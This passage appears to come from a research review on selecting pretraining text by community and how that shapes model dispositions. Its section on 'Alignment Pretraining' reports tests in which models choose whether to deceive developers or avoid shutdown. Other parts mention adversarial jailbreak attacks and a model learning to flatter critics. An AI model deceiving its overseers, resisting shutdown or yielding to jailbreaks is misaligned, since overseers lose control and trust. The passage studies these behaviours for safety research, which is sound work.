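Source rules like these are rare in Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports. Of their eight types of harm filtering, three involve choosing sources: relying on authoritative collections such as Wikipedia, starting from selected documents such as upvoted links, and blocking listed websites. They list only Falcon under blocked websites. Several early models, including BERT, relied on authoritative sources, but such sources can still contain toxic text. Gehman and colleagues scored 100,000 sentences from a large book collection in BERT's training data and found that 9.1% were toxic.

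Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey lists Dolma only under toxicity classifiers. The long Dolma paper describes its subreddit blocklist in one sentence and a footnote, and none of the survey's categories covers it. Other developers may have similar rules that the survey doesn't record.

Many reports would not reveal such a rule anyway. The survey found no mention of harm filtering for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Other reports mention it only vaguely. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, refers to "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without describing them. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent reports generally disclose less than earlier ones, though the newest models they cover date from around the start of 2025. Some developers could already be excluding banned communities without outsiders knowing.

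## Training experiments: what community text does to a model's dispositions

Selecting text from better communities is useful only if it changes how a model behaves. Researchers test this by training copies of a model on text from different sources, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the copies' behavior.

Some teams pretrain models from scratch. Others save money by training an existing model further on community text, as Caselli and colleagues did with HateBERT. When they measure the result also matters, because a base model, which has had only pretraining, may show a tendency that post-training later hides or removes.

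### Models trained further on one community

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *COMMUNITYLM*, trained one copy of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 4.7 million tweets by American Democrats and another on the same number by Republicans. They had each copy complete phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" a thousand times and scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative. They then compared the scores with a survey in which voters from both parties rated 30 public figures and social groups. With the phrasing that worked best, the copy with the more favourable completions matched the party that gave the higher rating in 97% of cases.

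This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Democrats gave the higher rating in 21 of the 30 cases, so always answering "Democrats" would score 70%. Searching each party's tweets for a surname and averaging the sentiment scored 93%. Training also repeated every tweet ten times, and 65% to 70% of the copies' completions already appeared in the training data, so much of the agreement may come from repeating training text.

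Evidence of a community's influence on a model would be more convincing if the influence appeared in tasks unlike the community's text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from Reddit and news sites, after removing posts that a classifier labelled hateful. On a political questionnaire scored from −10 to 10, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's position on social issues by 1.60 points on average, and news text moved it by 0.64. The largest shift, from 2.97 to −3.03, came from left-leaning subreddits. Most of the other shifts were small, and training with more data and more passes did not push the model to the extremes.

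The team then fine-tuned each RoBERTa copy on the same examples to detect hate speech. The copy trained on left-leaning subreddits scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people. The copy trained on right-leaning subreddits scored 88.0 and 86.9. These gaps are small, but they suggest that removing hateful posts one at a time leaves some of a community's outlook in the data.

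Neither team considered moderation. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, came closer by accident, because one of their six collections was from r/NoNewNormal, a subreddit opposed to pandemic restrictions that Reddit had since banned. They trained GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on each collection for two passes. They then gave each resulting model prompts about 15 social groups, such as "What is your opinion on women?", and collected 13,300 replies per model. Averaging the toxicity scores for the 15 groups gives:

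| Text used for further training | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| r/WallStreetBets | 0.40 |
| r/NoNewNormal (later banned) | 0.20 |
| Cryptocurrency subreddits | 0.16 |
| Comments about COVID-19 from across Reddit | 0.14 |
| A Muslim forum | 0.08 |
| A Christian forum | 0.06 |
| None (the original model) | 0.06 |

The model trained on r/WallStreetBets, a stock-trading forum that Reddit did not ban, was twice as toxic as the one trained on the banned forum. A developer who excluded only banned communities would have kept the text that produced the most toxic model.

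The comparison is rough because the collections differ in topic and tone. For that reason, Wald and Pfahler avoided ranking their models this way and preferred to compare how one model treated different groups. Their classifier also gives high toxicity scores to some harmless words, such as "gay", and members of r/WallStreetBets often swear at one another as a joke. Wald and Pfahler also found that only the banned forum's model was biased against Asian people. A ban may reflect prejudice or misinformation more than rudeness, so a toxicity score is a poor test of whether the ban identified bad text.

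### Removing whole sources from pretraining

These models were trained on their community's text last, with almost no other text mixed in, whereas pretraining mixes each source with many others. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to find out how much particular choices of data matter. For one group of models, they sorted the 22 sources of the Pile, a public corpus, into nine types and left out one type at a time.

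Leaving out social text, which made up 1.2% of the corpus, raised a combined score for toxic output by only 0.4%. Leaving out Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%, while leaving out books lowered it by 6.2% and leaving out OpenWeb, a collection of web pages, lowered it by 5.2%. Books are well edited but contain more profanity and sex than the other sources, so a source's reputation for quality doesn't predict its effect on toxicity.

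The result for books is fragile. The score averages the changes on three tests, and about two thirds of the drop comes from one of them, where the figure fell from 4.6 to 4.0 with a margin of error of 0.7 to 0.8. The team also trained each model only once. The result for social text is easier to believe, since a source that makes up 1% of a corpus can't have much effect unless its text is very unusual, and most single communities would make up far less than that.

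Longpre and colleagues also filtered another corpus by each document's toxicity score. Models trained on more strictly filtered data wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity, even after further training for that task. This trade-off suggested that removing hostile text might leave a model without a clear concept of hostility. Later studies tested whether that makes hostile output harder to suppress.

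### Adding 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on C4, a filtered web corpus, and added hostile text from 4chan, an anonymous message board with few restrictions. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The corpora ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

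They expected the added text to help because of how models store concepts. A concept, like a trait, often has its own direction in a model's internal activity, but a model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The team measured a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

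Here v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as one of them. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for, say, discussing religion, pushing the model away from toxicity also changes what it writes about religion.

Li and colleagues first trained a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Rare features were the most entangled, but they moved closer to the average for the other features as the team added more examples of them. The team also trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the internal activity of larger models. On average, these classifiers were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate for models trained with 25% 4chan data than for those trained with none.

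The team then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers. Steering pushes the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts that includes hostile statements about 13 minority groups.

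| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The untreated 4chan model was more toxic, as expected, but every treatment left it less toxic than the clean model. The pattern held on a second set of prompts, where the clean model scored 29.7 after preference training and the 4chan model scored 13.0. After preference training, ToxiGen scores fell from 38.9 with no 4chan data to 33.9 at 5%, 27.5 at 10% and 26.9 at 15%, then rose to 29.3 at 20%.

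Strong steering damaged the models' writing, so its scores are misleading on their own. It raised the 4chan model's loss (its error in predicting ordinary web text) from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering is a fairer test, and the weakly steered 4chan model had a toxicity of 16.3 and a loss of 2.65, both lower than the strongly steered clean model's 19.8 and 2.88. Preference training did almost none of this damage, with a loss of 2.73 for the 4chan model and 2.71 for the clean one.

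Li and colleagues also attacked the models with text optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% against the strongly steered clean one. With only 200 requests, this gap could easily be due to chance.

The experiment did not test adding the same amount of text from a civil forum, a control that matters a great deal for choosing communities. 4chan is hostile, but it is also informal conversation, which C4 has less of. Perhaps the extra conversation made the models easier to train, and the hostility had little to do with it.

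The models are also small, and concepts may take much more training to form than these models received. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that a sycophancy vector extracted after 210 billion tokens of pretraining could already steer the finished assistant, while the vector for "evil" did not work reliably until about 2.9 trillion. Li and colleagues trained their models on about 26 billion tokens, so a toxicity direction that was entangled with other features in their clean models might have separated with more training.

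### Popular posts from X

Text that isn't overtly hostile like 4chan's can also affect a model's habits. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four already-trained assistants, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, further on posts from X (formerly Twitter). They defined "junk" as posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, and used posts of more than 100 tokens with none as the control. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. The team then gave every model the same short round of instruction training.

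On average across the four models, the junk text harmed reasoning, the use of long documents and safety more than the control text did. The team also mixed the two kinds of text in different proportions for Llama 3 8B, one of the four models. All scores run from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Before training on posts | 0% junk | 50% junk | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
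| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 29.4 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 24.0 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 31.0 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 68.0 | 64.3 |

The fall in reasoning is the clearest result because it grew steadily with the share of junk. The model trained entirely on junk gave no reasoning in 84% of its wrong answers, apparently because it had learned to answer in the style of a short post.

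The changes in personality are harder to interpret. In the personality test, the model reads descriptions of situations and chooses among possible responses. Psychopathy rose by 73.5 points, but 37.5 of those points appeared after training on long, unpopular posts alone. It also fell as the share of junk rose from 0% to 50%, then jumped again. Narcissism dropped below its original level at first. When Xing and colleagues instead had another model label posts as junk for being superficial or attention-seeking, narcissism was slightly lower with all junk than with none. Training on text from X clearly changed the model's answers, but there is only weak evidence that popular posts in particular make a model callous.

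Selecting by popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points relative to the matching control, compared with 10.0 for selecting by length alone. Selecting by length did more harm to safety, raising the risk score by 28.6 points, compared with 6.4 for popularity. Developers who use votes to select text therefore risk weakening a model's reasoning, even when the popular posts are similar in length to other posts.

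The damage was also hard to repair. Xing and colleagues trained the junk-trained model on up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and its reasoning score still ended 17.3 points below the original model's. But junk was the last large body of text these models were trained on before instruction training, so the same posts scattered through a pretraining corpus would probably have a weaker effect.

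### Documents about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* used a much larger scale and followed its models through post-training. It pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on unfiltered web text. A second was trained on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of documents. Two others were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

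The team then gave each model situations in which an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid shutdown. The model chose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, which went against its developers' intentions. Some questions matched situations in the synthetic documents, and others came from textbooks that the documents did not cover.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
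|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a large effect that carried over to new questions. The effect of the bad documents was small and did not carry over. Filtering helped on its own, but combining it with the good documents gave about the same result as using the good documents alone.

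All four models then received the same post-training, including supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good documents. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25. This is the best evidence so far for the proposal's third premise, that a disposition learned in pretraining can survive post-training. The drawback was a drop of two to four points in average scores on tests of ability.

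The good documents also worked when they were added only in the last 1% of base-model training, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. A developer could perhaps test community text similarly, by training an existing model on it instead of paying for a full pretraining run.

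But the synthetic documents are very different from forum text. They describe AI systems directly, and the team generated thousands for each matching question. It is easy to see why an AI assistant would imitate an AI in a story, but much less clear that it would imitate a forum member who admits to misreading a medical trial. The post-training also focused on misuse and toxicity rather than the kinds of misconduct in the test, so more targeted training might have shrunk the gap further. Finally, the team had the resources for only one run of each model, and the test involved choosing between two described actions, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

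### Does it help to remove hostile text?

Adding hostile text made models worse before post-training in both the 4chan and the AI experiments. The dispute is over what happens after post-training, and several results favour exposing a model to some bad behaviour. The 4chan experiment is one. In another, the model that had seen documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unfiltered model did. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that, as with 4chan, early exposure may have made the behaviour easier for post-training to target.

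Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Pretraining* that excluding unsafe text from pretraining can make a model less safe. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them safety training, then trained them further on mathematics problems and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. A model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of requests, while one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%. Restoring some of the unsafe material in rewritten form, with explanations of the harm, reduced the figure to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals reduced it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons as well reduced it to 20.0%.

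A follow-up paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), compared models of the same size that saw only safe text for all, 60%, 20% or none of their pretraining. The model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe base model under ordinary text generation. The safest were those that switched to a mixture with rewritten harmful material and refusals after 20% or 60% of pretraining. This comparison can't show that exposure to harmful material made the models safer, because the models that saw it also saw examples of how to respond to it.

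Both studies measured compliance with harmful requests rather than hostility. A model has to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it, so knowing less about dangerous topics can make it worse at refusing, but it may not need detailed knowledge of insults to be polite.

The effect of removing knowledge from a model can also depend on how a developer removes it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed a field of knowledge, such as medicine, from pretraining and then trained models to refuse questions about it. Removing individual tokens made the refusals easier to teach, while models that had lost whole documents generalised poorly. The researchers think that a model can learn to refuse when it meets unfamiliar tokens. A model could not learn to recognise hostility this way, because most insults are made of familiar words. Excluding whole communities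 may also lead to the poor generalisation seen with whole documents, although nobody has tested filtering that coarse.

There are still good reasons not to treat these results as a case for keeping hostile communities. The strongest evidence in favor of exposure comes from comparing training data that includes some 4chan text with data that has almost no hostile text, and excluding known hostile communities would not produce a corpus that clean. Park and colleagues estimated that about 4% of surviving comments on ordinary subreddits in 2020 broke a sitewide norm. In the replica of GPT-2's corpus, only 3% of the documents had been shared on banned or quarantined subreddits. Training data without these communities would still contain plenty of hostile text, which also limits the benefit of excluding them.

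Suppressed behaviour can also return. In Maini and colleagues' study, models pretrained on raw web text seemed as safe as the others immediately after safety training, but their rate of compliance with harmful requests nearly quadrupled after further training on unrelated mathematics. Li and colleagues did not report a test of this kind on their 4chan models. If ordinary further training restored the toxicity those models had before treatment, pretraining on 4chan would be a bad choice for developers who let others adapt their models. The advantage from 4chan data also varied with the treatment, from 11.4 points after preference training to only 1.7 after supervised fine-tuning.

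Timing also matters. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the models remained more misaligned after post-training when documents about misaligned AI were added late in training. The proposal gives each community one weight for all of pretraining, but if a developer keeps hostile text, these results suggest using it early and reducing its weight later.

The most consistent benefit came from text where someone recognises bad behaviour and responds to it well. The documents about well-behaved AI often describe a system that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, and Maini and colleagues' refusals and moral lessons are similar. The closest equivalent in a forum is a thread where a member answers a provocation calmly or a moderator explains a removal. If forum text has the same effect, the best training data would come from communities that handle conflict well in public rather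 than those whose filters hide it.

None of these experiments used moderation history to choose communities. To test the proposal, researchers could train separate models on the same base corpus, adding an equal amount of text from well-moderated forums, sanctioned forums or 4chan, with topics matched as closely as possible. They would need to measure each model's dispositions before post-training, after it, and again after some unrelated further training. Preparing the data is getting easier because *RedditPersona* (2026) provides tools for turning the same Reddit posts into training sets under several definitions of a community. Researchers could group subreddits by moderation record in the same way.

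## Selection by community compared with selection by document

A developer who wants to reduce hostile text, or include more of a better kind, can select whole communities or single documents. Selecting whole communities loses more good text, so it is worth doing only if the community label adds information that a document classifier lacks. The proposal's fourth premise is that the label does add such information. Whether it does depends on how much communities differ from one another compared with how much documents differ within each community.

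### How much of a trait lies between communities

Suppose every document has a score for some trait, such as hostility. That score has three parts:

score = overall mean + the community's difference from that mean + the document's difference from its community

Let B be the variance of the community differences and W the variance of the document differences. The share of all variation that lies between communities is

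ρ = B ÷ (B + W)

If a developer knows only which community a document came from, the best guess at its score is the community's mean score. That guess explains a share ρ of the variation in scores among documents, and measuring the mean more precisely can't raise that share.

The mean itself is easy to measure. When a developer averages n random documents from each community, the averages vary because communities differ (B) and because of luck in the sampling (W ÷ n). The reliability of an average is the share of this variance that comes from real differences:

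reliability = B ÷ (B + W ÷ n) = nρ ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.05 and 100 documents per community, the reliability is 5 ÷ 5.95, or 0.84. The developer can therefore rank the communities quite accurately, but differences between communities account for only 5% of the variation among documents. The other 95% is variation among documents in the same community, which a rule that keeps or drops whole communities cannot select on.

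Even the ranking is poor for small communities. With five documents the reliability is only 0.21, so the developer should rely mostly on the overall mean. If two of a forum's five documents are hostile and the overall mean is 5%, a sensible estimate of the forum's hostile rate is 0.21 × 40% + 0.79 × 5%, or about 12%.

Figures from Park and colleagues give a rough value of ρ for rule-breaking on Reddit. In 2016–17, the share of surviving comments that broke a sitewide norm averaged 4.9% across 97 subreddits, with a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points. A yes-or-no trait with an average rate p has a total variance of p(1 − p). Dividing the variance between subreddits by this total gives a ρ of about 0.040² ÷ (0.049 × 0.951), or 0.03. Sampling error inflates this estimate because annotators labelled only 32 flagged comments per subreddit, while the method's fixed 1% rate for unflagged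 comments lowers it by hiding real differences between subreddits.

This is far below the 43% to 62% that Ostendorff found between websites for page classifier scores. Those scores probably depend on topic and format, which pages on one site tend to share, while insults appear in small numbers almost everywhere.

A community label can be useful even when ρ is low. The violation rate in r/politics, for example, was 16 times the rate in r/AskHistorians. But about 85% of the surviving comments in r/politics broke no sitewide norm.

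### Combining the label with a classifier

A developer can use both signals. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged document is bad are

odds = (bad documents ÷ good documents in its community) × (share of bad documents flagged ÷ share of good documents flagged)

The second factor is the classifier's likelihood ratio. If a classifier flags 80% of bad documents and 5% of good ones, the ratio is 16. In a clean forum where 2% of documents are bad, a flag raises the odds that a document is bad from 2:98 to 32:98, or about 25%, so most flags are wrong. In a rough forum where 20% of documents are bad, a flag raises the odds from 20:80 to 320:80, or 80%.

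The label also matters for documents that the classifier passes. Their likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or 0.21, so an unflagged document from the rough forum still has a 5% chance of being bad. That is higher than the 2% chance for an unchecked document from the clean forum.

If each forum has 1,000 documents, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Bad documents removed | Good documents lost | Bad share of what remains |
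|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 0 | 11.0% |
| Drop the rough forum | 200 | 800 | 2.0% |
| Drop flagged documents from both forums | 176 | 89 | 2.5% |
| Drop flagged documents from the rough forum only | 160 | 40 | 3.3% |
| Drop the rough forum and flagged documents from the clean one | 216 | 849 | 0.4% |

Dropping the rough forum discards four good documents for each bad one. The classifier alone achieves almost the same purity and loses about a ninth as many good documents. Using the label to decide where to trust the classifier loses even fewer good documents per bad one removed, at one for every four. Dropping the forum makes sense only for a developer who needs very clean text and has more than enough of it.

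The community label becomes more useful relative to the classifier as the classifier gets worse. In the simulation of r/videos that Park and colleagues describe, the flags caught about 87% of violations but also 21% of acceptable comments, a likelihood ratio of only 4. At that ratio, a flagged document in the rough forum has a 50% chance of being bad. The odds of a violation are about 19 times higher in r/politics than in r/AskHistorians, so the community label can be more informative than a flag when comparing communities at the extremes.

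Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the likelihood ratio is right for the community. If members of the rough forum swear at each other as a joke, the classifier might flag 20% of their good documents instead of 5%. The ratio would drop from 16 to 4, and a developer who still assumed 16 would be far too confident that a flagged document was bad. The same problem arises when a classifier wrongly flags good documents because of their dialect.

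Park and colleagues' figures suggest that the classifier had not already picked up the community's character from its vocabulary and topics, which would also have made the label redundant. If it had, a flagged comment would be equally likely to be a violation in every community. Only about 1% of unflagged comments were violations, so more than 14% of the flagged comments in r/politics must have been violations to bring the overall rate to 14.46%. In r/AskHistorians the share must have been below 1%, which probably means that annotators found no violations among the 32 flagged comments they read.

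This is some of the best available evidence for the fourth premise, but it has two limits. First, the classifiers averaged word vectors, much as fastText does, and the label might add less to a stronger model. Second, the useful fact about each subreddit was its measured rate of violations. A moderation history helps only as far as it predicts that rate, and removal rates predict it badly. A developer could test whether moderation histories help by having people judge a few hundred documents from each of several dozen forums, then checking whether the forums' records improve on predictions from a good classifier's scores.

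### Coarser and finer selection in practice

Several teams have selected text in larger or smaller units and measured how well the resulting models predict text or answer test questions. These are measures of capability, so only some of the lessons are likely to apply to dispositions.

Thrush and colleagues based their ranking of web domains on a comparison of every pair of models k and l. For each domain j:

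score(j) = sum over pairs of sign(benchmark error of k − benchmark error of l) × (rank of k's loss on j − rank of l's loss on j)

A domain scores high if models that predict its text better also tend to do better on the benchmark. The researchers ranked 9,841 domains this way and trained small models on 3.2 billion tokens. Their page classifier did slightly better than selecting whole domains, and they suggest this is because it judges each page separately.

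They later tested the method on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and 22 benchmarks. It gave consistent gains on raw web text but none on a pool that other filters had already cleaned thoroughly. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.32 in the raw pool, but only from 0.23 to 0.33 in the cleaned pool. Ranking sources helps little when they are all about equally good, and this should be as true for civility as for test scores. A developer who already runs a strong page filter may therefore gain little from weighting communities.

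The page classifier's advantage also suggests that moderation records could supply training examples for a document classifier instead of directly determining which text to select. The usual risk is that the classifier would learn to recognize topics rather than how people treat each other.

Documents can also be selected in groups based on content rather than source. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, grouped documents by similarity of content into a tree, with broad clusters at the top and narrow ones below. Their algorithm draws a sample from a cluster and has a language model judge it. If nearly all of the sample is good, the algorithm keeps the whole cluster, and if nearly all of it is bad, it discards the cluster. Otherwise it splits the cluster and repeats the process on each part. Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on 172 billion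 tokens chosen this way, did better on eight benchmarks than models trained on a random selection.

The method is efficient only if a few nearly pure clusters cover most of the data, because the number of documents the language model has to read depends on how many such clusters are needed. If "bad" means breaking a sitewide norm, subreddits can be nearly all good but not nearly all bad. Even r/politics is about 85% good, so the algorithm would never discard it whole. With a strict threshold, it would split the subreddit into smaller groups, such as threads, and look for bad ones there. This is a better procedure than judging the whole community at once, and it requires no moderation history.

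Selection can also be much finer than a document. In the medical experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removing individual tokens did less damage to related knowledge, such as biology, than removing whole documents did for the same loss of medical ability. The gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on token-filtered data performed only as well on medicine as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

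A medical fact often depends on a few technical words, so deleting those words removes most of it. Dispositions are less likely to work that way. Deleting tokens can remove slurs, but no particular token makes a reply patient or evasive. The experiment is good evidence that coarse filters discard useful text, but only weak evidence that selecting by the smallest unit is best for shaping behaviour.

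How much that waste matters depends on how much text a developer can spare. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. They trained models of various sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, did best with the whole sample. Large models also coped with added documents made of random letters, and adding documents with shuffled words eventually improved most of their results.

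These results apply when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models trained on the same text many times. The team estimates that an unfiltered 240-trillion-token crawl could become the best choice when training uses around 10^30 arithmetic operations. As training approaches that scale, discarding four good documents to remove one bad one becomes harder to justify.

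But Mohri and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web, educational and synthetic text. A model that has learned to tell junk from good prose can predict both well, and its loss doesn't show which kind it will tend to write. Training on a hostile forum's archive might lower a model's loss and still make its writing ruder. The finding helps show how much excluding data might raise loss, but leaves open how exclusion affects a model's dispositions.

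### Blocking whole servers

Administrators on some social networks already select by community. Mastodon and Pleroma are programs that let anyone run a small social network on their own server, with its own members and rules. The servers exchange posts, so a member of one can follow people on others. An administrator can't discipline another server's members, and often responds to trouble from them by blocking the entire server.

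Hassan, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web*, measured how many harmless people are affected by blocks against servers. Only 15.5% of the 1,298 Pleroma servers they studied over about four months had been blocked, but these held 86.2% of all users and 88.7% of all posts. A developer who excluded every blocked server would lose most of the network's users and posts.

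The team then scored 59,300 public posts by 1,620 people on blocked servers, excluding single-user servers. They classed a post as harmful if it scored at least 0.8 for toxicity, profanity or sexual content, and a person as harmful if their posts averaged at least 0.8 on any one of these. By that definition, 95.8% of the people were harmless. The figure was 86.4% with a threshold of 0.5 and 97.3% with 0.9.

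This overstates the number of innocent people. Somebody who wrote threats in a third of their posts and talked about gardening in the rest would count as harmless, because their average score would stay below 0.8. The ratio of posts is more useful for choosing training data. Excluding these servers would discard 11 harmless posts for each harmful one. That is a worse ratio than for the rough forum in the example above, although the scores would have missed hostility in polite words and counted some friendly swearing as harmful.

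The number of blocks is also a poor measure of how hostile a server is. Neckbeard.xyz had 61 blocks and an average toxicity score of 0.13, while poa.st had 51 blocks and twice that score. Servers with more posts tended to receive more blocks (a rank correlation of 0.38), so the count partly measures size, as removal counts do on Reddit.

Blocks are just as widespread on Mastodon. *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,413 servers over a year. About 932 of them issued blocks, and 4,848, or about 90%, received at least one. The sample includes only servers that appeared in both the follower data and the block data, so this share is probably too high for Mastodon as a whole. Even so, a single block provides little information about a server.

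Agreement among many administrators is more informative. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared list, Seirdy Tier-0, that generally includes a server only if at least 15 of 27 other blocklists do. A developer could use such a list much as Dolma's team used lists of banned subreddits. But the reasons for blocks are often missing. Of 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users, 364 published their blocklists and 169 gave reasons. Among those 169, 70% mentioned spam, 50% harassment or trolling, and 38% hate speech. Nearly a quarter mentioned Facebook or its owner, Meta, which may reflect objections to the company more than to users' behavior.

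Zhang and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, nearly all of them moderators. One described borderline cases in which a user had behaved badly enough to be suspended but the user's server had done nothing to deserve a block. Others worried that blocking too readily would harm new servers that were still learning to moderate.

A block doesn't appear to improve what people on the blocked server write. *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw, 2024) studied 214 blocks and 661 accounts that had been in contact across the servers involved. Compared with similar accounts elsewhere, those on blocked servers posted less afterwards, but their posts were no more or less toxic. Account owners usually weren't told about the block, so they had little reason to change. As with Reddit's quarantines, a developer has no grounds to treat text written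 after the sanction as better than text written before it.

Administrators have good reason to act against whole communities, since they are volunteers who need to stop abuse quickly and have no authority over the people responsible. A developer has the text itself and time to examine it. Hassan and colleagues recommend that even administrators act against individual users where they can, perhaps with help from classifiers. Developers could also select training data by author, though the members of Reddit's banned forums wrote differently inside those forums than outside them.

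### Traits that show only across an exchange

The best argument for selecting data by community rather than by document is that some dispositions, such as willingness to concede a point, don't show in a single comment. Tone can also depend on context. "Great argument!" is praise after a careful explanation but sarcasm after an insult.

Research on toxicity gives some idea of how much context affects the judgment of a single comment. In *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020), two groups of crowd workers judged the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, but only one group also read the preceding comment and the discussion's title. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were judged toxic only with the context, and four only without it.

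The group that saw the context judged only 16 comments toxic, and more than half of those had seemed harmless to the group that judged them without context. These numbers are tiny, and because different people judged the two versions, ordinary disagreement probably accounts for some of the changes.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on another 20,000 comments, half of them labelled in context, and found no evidence that including the preceding comment improved accuracy. They attributed this to how rarely context matters. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) reports that in earlier work, context changed people's judgements, but models that used it did no better and sometimes did worse.

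In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) collected labels for 10,000 posts both with and without the preceding post. They then trained models to identify the rare posts that people would judge differently in context. The models worked well enough to be useful in practice. A developer could use one to pick out the few comments that need a slower classifier with access to the thread.

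Newer classifiers label whole conversations. *DeTox-Fed* (2026) classifies conversations on Mastodon and Pleroma as toxic or not. On Pleroma, adding information about the sentiment of the posts raised its macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, from 61.6% to 69.6%. Its best score, 70.1%, came from leaving out a description of the reply tree, so knowing who replied to whom added little for toxicity. The labels came from a toxicity threshold, and the result may not hold for a trait such as conceding a point, where the order of replies is essential.

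A classifier could also process whole threads, since current language models can follow a long argument and judge whether somebody conceded a point. Running such a model on billions of pages would be expensive, but a developer could use it to label a sample and train a cheaper classifier on those labels, or run it only on clusters whose quality was still uncertain after a smaller sample. Where the full thread is available, the community label is therefore a worse substitute for reading the text.

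Selecting threads, however, can distort the habit a developer wants to teach. Suppose that members of a forum concede 60% of the time when a critic is right and 10% of the time when the critic is wrong. If critics are right in half of 100 disputes, 35 disputes end in a concession, and 30 of those concessions are deserved. A classifier that keeps only the threads with a concession produces a corpus in which people always give way to criticism. A model trained on it might learn to flatter critics by agreeing with any objection. Keeping all 100 disputes preserves the habit of conceding more often when the critic is right. Nobody has tested whether models learn this habit better from whole communities than from selected threads.

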